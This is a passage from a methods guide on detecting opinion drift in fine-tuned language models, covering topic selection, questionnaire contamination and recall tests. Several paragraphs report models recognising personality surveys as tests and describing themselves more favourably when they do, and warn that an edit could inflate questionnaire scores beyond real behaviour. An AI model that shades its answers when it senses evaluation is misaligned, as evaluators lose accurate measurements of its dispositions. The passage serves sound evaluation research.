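| Harmful requests, stereotypes, moral judgements | existing benchmarks | Unrelated |

She should ask a colleague to mark the items independently, then discuss any they mark differently. They are likely to disagree about gun law. It belongs with the unrelated items if agreeableness as a whole has little to do with politics, but if her training examples mostly reward compassion, she has some reason to call it a correlate. For values, she can check her guesses against the European Social Survey, in which the same people respond to the 21 portraits and answer political questions.

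First-token scoring takes little enough compute that a researcher can ask every suitable question in OpinionQA. With open prompts, she has to trade off the number of topics against the number of prompts per topic. If she can run 600 prompts and the changes on individual prompts have a standard deviation of .25, six topics with 100 prompts each would let her detect a shift as small as .07 on a topic. The smallest detectable shift would rise to .18 if she used forty topics with 15 prompts each. Since an agreeable persona may produce changes scattered across topics, she could begin with the forty topics and then write new prompts for any where opinion seems to have shifted.

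A preview that takes little compute can help the developer choose topics before she trains anything. Graham and colleagues put five training examples into the original model's prompt and asked it to continue in the same style and with the same values. For Econ-Left, this moved the model's answers on all ten free-text topics to the left by .13 to .19, almost as much as fine-tuning did. For Econ-Right, it moved answers on criminal justice .07 to the left, whereas fine-tuning moved them .28 to the right. The developer can therefore use the preview to add topics to her list, but a lack of change in the preview isn't a good reason to remove one.

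When a researcher publishes her results, she should include the list of topics and the marks she gave them. If she reports no drift on gun law, privacy and climate, readers can then see from the list that she never asked about trade unions.

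## Whether models have already seen the questions

Most of the questions in the developer's battery have been on the web for years. Companies train language models on web text, so her model's training data may include the questions, which researchers call contamination. On an exam, contamination raises the score because the training data also includes the right answers. An opinion question about gun law has no right answer, so the effect depends on what else the training data contains about the question.

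### What a model may have read

The wording of the questions is easy to find. Santurkar and colleagues took theirs directly from Pew's public surveys, and *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* reprints all 62 Political Compass statements in an appendix. The wording alone doesn't indicate what to answer, but the scoring key might, since a model trained on the key could avoid the answers that count as authoritarian. Academics who design questionnaires usually publish the key. The Political Compass website doesn't, although researchers have worked out much of it.

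A model that has read published poll results could reproduce them, including figures such as the share of Americans who want stricter gun laws. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) compares GPT-4o mini's predictions with a 2022 election survey and acknowledges that the model's undisclosed training data may have included summaries of that survey.

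Models' training data may also include articles about how other models score, like the 12 that Röttger and colleagues reviewed. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models and reported that most scored left of centre. A model trained on such articles could have learned that chatbots are expected to score on the left.

The last source of contamination is the edit's own training data, which the developer controls.

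### When the edit contains survey questions

In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict how Americans answer polls. The training part of their dataset, SubPOP, has 3,229 Pew questions and the answers of 22 groups, such as Southerners and college graduates. They left out every survey wave that OpinionQA draws on, then tested the models on about 500 OpinionQA questions.

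The models' answers moved much closer to people's. For Mistral 7B, the average Wasserstein distance fell from .153 to .096. An even spread over the options would score .178, and resampling the human respondents gives .031. Across the four models, the distance fell by 32 to 40 per cent compared with the best prompting method, going by the reported averages. (The abstract gives a figure of up to 46 per cent.)

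This is a success for Suh and colleagues, who wanted their models to imitate respondents. But a developer who included such data in an edit could no longer use OpinionQA to look for drift, because the answers would shift whether or not the model's views had changed elsewhere. Training on only a quarter of the data produced 72 to 78 per cent of the improvement.

Removing the battery's exact questions from the training data wouldn't solve this. The improvement was about as large on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs, so it can't come mainly from copied Pew questions. The models had learned more generally how Americans' poll answers are distributed.

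An agreeableness dataset is unlikely to contain opinion polls, but it could easily contain questions about trust or kindness that resemble those in the battery. To find similar questions in two sets, Suh and colleagues converted each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings across the sets. With their embedding model, a similarity threshold of .87 caught every pair of questions with the same meaning. The developer could compare her training examples with her battery in the same way, then read the closest pairs.

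### Tests for memorised questionnaires

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four questionnaires, including the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) and a 40-item version of Schwartz's values questionnaire (PVQ-40). They used five tasks:

- **Recite the item.** The model received the questionnaire's name and an item number, and had to produce the text. The score is how similar its reply was in meaning to the real item.
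- **Fill the gap.** The model saw an item with its most informative word hidden and had to supply the word.
- **Name the dimension.** Given a list of what the questionnaire measures, such as care and loyalty, the model matched each item to one of them.
- **Score the options.** The model said how many points each answer earns.
- **Hit a target.** The model chose the answer that would produce a given score.

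In the table, higher scores are better for the first three tasks. The last two tasks show average errors in points, so lower is better. The reference for reciting is the similarity between an item and a general description of what it measures. For filling gaps, the reference is the score of a model near the bottom of the 21 models, and for the other tasks it is the score expected from guessing.

| Task | MFQ: reference | MFQ: average model | MFQ: GPT-5 | PVQ-40: reference | PVQ-40: average model | PVQ-40: GPT-5 |
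|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recite the item | .30 | .17 | .31 | .41 | .37 | .54 |
| Fill the gap | .25 | .35 | .81 | .41 | .57 | .88 |
| Name the dimension | .20 | .95 | 1.00 | .10 | .91 | .99 |
| Score the options | 1.94 | .70 | .03 | 1.94 | .28 | .00 |
| Hit a target | 2.17 | .68 | .39 | 2.17 | .35 | .01 |

Han and colleagues conclude that contamination is strong, especially for PVQ-40 and a Big Five inventory. In the first row, the average model came no closer to the real items than a general description does, so that row doesn't support their conclusion for the average model. The results in the last three rows are impressive, but a model could do well on those tasks without having seen the questionnaire. For example, anyone who reads an item about emotional suffering and a list of five moral foundations can tell that the item belongs under care.

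The evidence is stronger for GPT-5, which supplied the hidden word in more than four-fifths of the items. Some of these were probably good guesses, and Han and colleagues had no model known to be uncontaminated for comparison. But the average model filled only 35 and 57 per cent of the same gaps. Averaged over all four questionnaires, the rate rose from 34 per cent for the smallest GPT-5 model to 54 per cent for the middle one and 79 per cent for the largest. Models released since then may well have memorised more of the questionnaires.

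Refusals make the recitation scores hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 97 per cent of the requests to recite the MFQ, so its near-perfect score of .95 is based on about three replies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused almost every request to recite PVQ-40 but filled 82 per cent of the gaps, so a model that refuses to recite a questionnaire may still know it.

A model can also recognise a questionnaire as a test without remembering its items. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* that GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90 per cent of the time from only five questions. GPT-4 also described itself more favourably when it saw more questions at once. Its agreeableness score rose from 3.64 out of 5 with one question per prompt to 4.41 with twenty. Paraphrasing the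 questions made little difference, so memorised wording can't explain the effect.

### OpinionQA and the Political Compass Test

Neither OpinionQA nor the Political Compass Test was among the four questionnaires, and there seems to be no published recall test of either. Indirect evidence suggests that models aren't simply reproducing poll results. If the models that Santurkar and colleagues tested had been doing so with Pew's published figures, their answers would have been much closer to the public's. Those models date from 2022 or earlier, though, and the results have had more time to enter the training data of later ones.

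In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of models' answers in the training text. They asked eight models 32 questions about US Supreme Court cases and searched five large text collections for documents on the same cases. They then used Llama 3 70B to rate how strongly each document supported the court's decision. Answers from two versions of OLMo, a model with public training data, correlated at .63 and .57 with the stance of the documents in OLMo's own training collection. Most of the eight models' answers did not correlate significantly with those of the people surveyed.

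The ratings are rough. They correlated at .68 with human ratings on a sample of 80 documents, and the model that produced them was also one of the eight tested. But a later study, *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), also reports a strong correlation of .88 between training text and models' stances across eight policy issues.

A model that favours gun control because it was trained on many arguments for it isn't contaminated, since training on such arguments is how models acquire views. These correlations therefore make it less likely that the models are reciting poll results. Neither study tested whether the models remember particular survey questions.

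### What recall does to a before-and-after comparison

Suppose that a share $\lambda$ of a model's answer comes from a recalled answer $c$, such as a published poll result, and the rest comes from its view $v$. The battery then reads

$$r = \lambda c + (1-\lambda)v.$$

With primes for the values after the edit, and assuming that the recalled answer itself stays the same, the observed change is

$$r' - r = (1-\lambda')(v'-v) + (\lambda'-\lambda)(c-v).$$

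The first term is real drift, reduced by the share of the answer that comes from recall. The second is apparent drift, which arises when the edit changes how much the model relies on recall. If that reliance stays constant, the second term is zero, so recall can't create false drift, though it can still hide real drift.

In a hypothetical example, a model's support for stricter gun laws falls from 70 to 50 per cent, but 60 per cent of its answer comes from a poll it memorized during training, in which 60 per cent of people supported them.

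| Case | View | Share recalled | Battery reads | Observed change | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real drift, constant recall | 70 → 50 | .6 → .6 | 64 → 56 | −8 | −20 |
| No drift, weaker recall | 70 → 70 | .6 → .2 | 64 → 68 | +4 | 0 |
| No drift, constant recall | 70 → 70 | .6 → .6 | 64 → 64 | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, recall hides more than half of the drift. With 100 correlated items on the topic, the smallest shift the developer could reliably detect was 12 points, so she would probably miss the measured change of 8 points and conclude that the model's opinions had barely changed. A user who asked for an essay on gun law might get the full 20-point change, because an essay prompt doesn't trigger recall of the poll.

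A control edit helps only with the second case. If fine-tuning of any kind weakens recall, the control will show the same 4-point rise, and the developer can subtract it. In the first case, the control shows no change, so subtracting it leaves the 8 points as they were.

A recalled share of .6 is probably too high for most poll questions. Graham and colleagues' music training could hardly have moved GPT-4.1's OpinionQA answers so far if memory had fixed most of them. Memory could still have had a smaller effect, because the shift might have been larger on questions that GPT-4.1 had never seen.

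The edit could also change how the model behaves when it recognises a test. If agreeableness training strengthens a model's tendency to present itself favourably, its questionnaire scores could rise more than its everyday behaviour changes. Kaplan saw no sign of this problem in his safety questions, where the most test-like probes drifted no less than the others. The risk is greater with personality questionnaires. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) reports that nine models gave strongly flattering answers about themselves on rating scales, and that having them choose between equally flattering statements substantially reduced the bias. Asking one question per prompt, without mentioning a survey, also gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested.

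### Remedies and their costs

The developer can test for memorised questions by giving the model the first half of each one and asking for the rest. She should include newly written questions in the same style, to see how often the model completes a question it can't have read. Running the test before and after the edit also shows whether recall has changed. She has to count refusals separately, because a more agreeable model may be more willing to try. To test for memorised poll results, she can ask the model what percentage of Americans chose each option. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) proposes that a model should give nearly exact figures if it has memorised the results, and approximate ones if it is inferring them.

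Testing whether a model can complete survey questions takes little compute. A researcher can then compare opinion drift on the questions the model seems to know with drift on the others. However, the model may have seen a question even if it fails to complete it.

Paraphrases are also easy to write, and they make a question harder to match to text the model has memorised. However, the topic may still trigger the model's memory of the poll, and the new wording may change the question's meaning.

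New questions on the same topics avoid both problems, but good ones take work to write. *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires* (2025) used a model to write statements about political trust, based on a section of the World Values Survey, and tested them on 50 simulated respondents. People still had to assess the result. A model asked to write new items may also reproduce old ones from memory, so the developer should compare its drafts with the originals.

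New questions also come without human answers. A researcher can still compare the model's answers before and after the edit, but can't calculate representativeness or the partisan gap, because both formulas require people's answers to that particular question. Reusing the answers to the old question isn't safe, since people's answers can change with the wording.

Simulated respondents can't replace a survey of people either. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) concludes that simulations were good enough to rank new questions, but that averages, variances and the size of group differences still have to come from people. The model's predictions were registered before anyone had answered the questions, so it couldn't have memorised the results. Getting the human figures means paying for a survey, and the one Xu and colleagues used had at least 1,500 respondents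 per question.

Recent polls already include human answers, so researchers don't have to pay to collect them, but the polls must be newer than the model's training data. *BioStudyBench* (2026) lists the cutoff dates that developers publish: June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5, 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra and September 2025 for the open model Qwen3.8 27B. OpinionQA's questions date from 2021 at the latest, before all three cutoffs. Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date is not a substitute for using newer polls, because models still use the later knowledge, as *BioStudyBench* notes.

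Pew runs about 20 surveys a year, so a developer who edits Qwen3.8 has far more surveys from after the model's cutoff to choose from than one who edits Opus 5.5. She still has to check the wording, because pollsters repeat questions to track trends, so a new poll may include old ones. The examples used to train the edit may also be more recent than the original model's cutoff.

If drift looks larger on the recent questions than on the old ones, recall may have hidden drift on the old ones, or the recent questions may cover topics that the edit affected more. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) shows how to separate these explanations, using forecasting questions about the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data extended beyond that period, had an average error score of .136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended before it, scored .204. The two models performed about equally on questions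 that were new to both, so the difference probably came from what DeepSeek had already read.

The developer could apply the same edit to two models with cutoffs on either side of a poll, but this doubles the training, and the models may respond differently to the edit for reasons unrelated to the cutoff. It would be less work to keep OpinionQA for the human comparison and add about a hundred new questions on the topics she cares about most. If both sets show similar drift, recall of the OpinionQA questions probably isn't reducing the measured drift by much.
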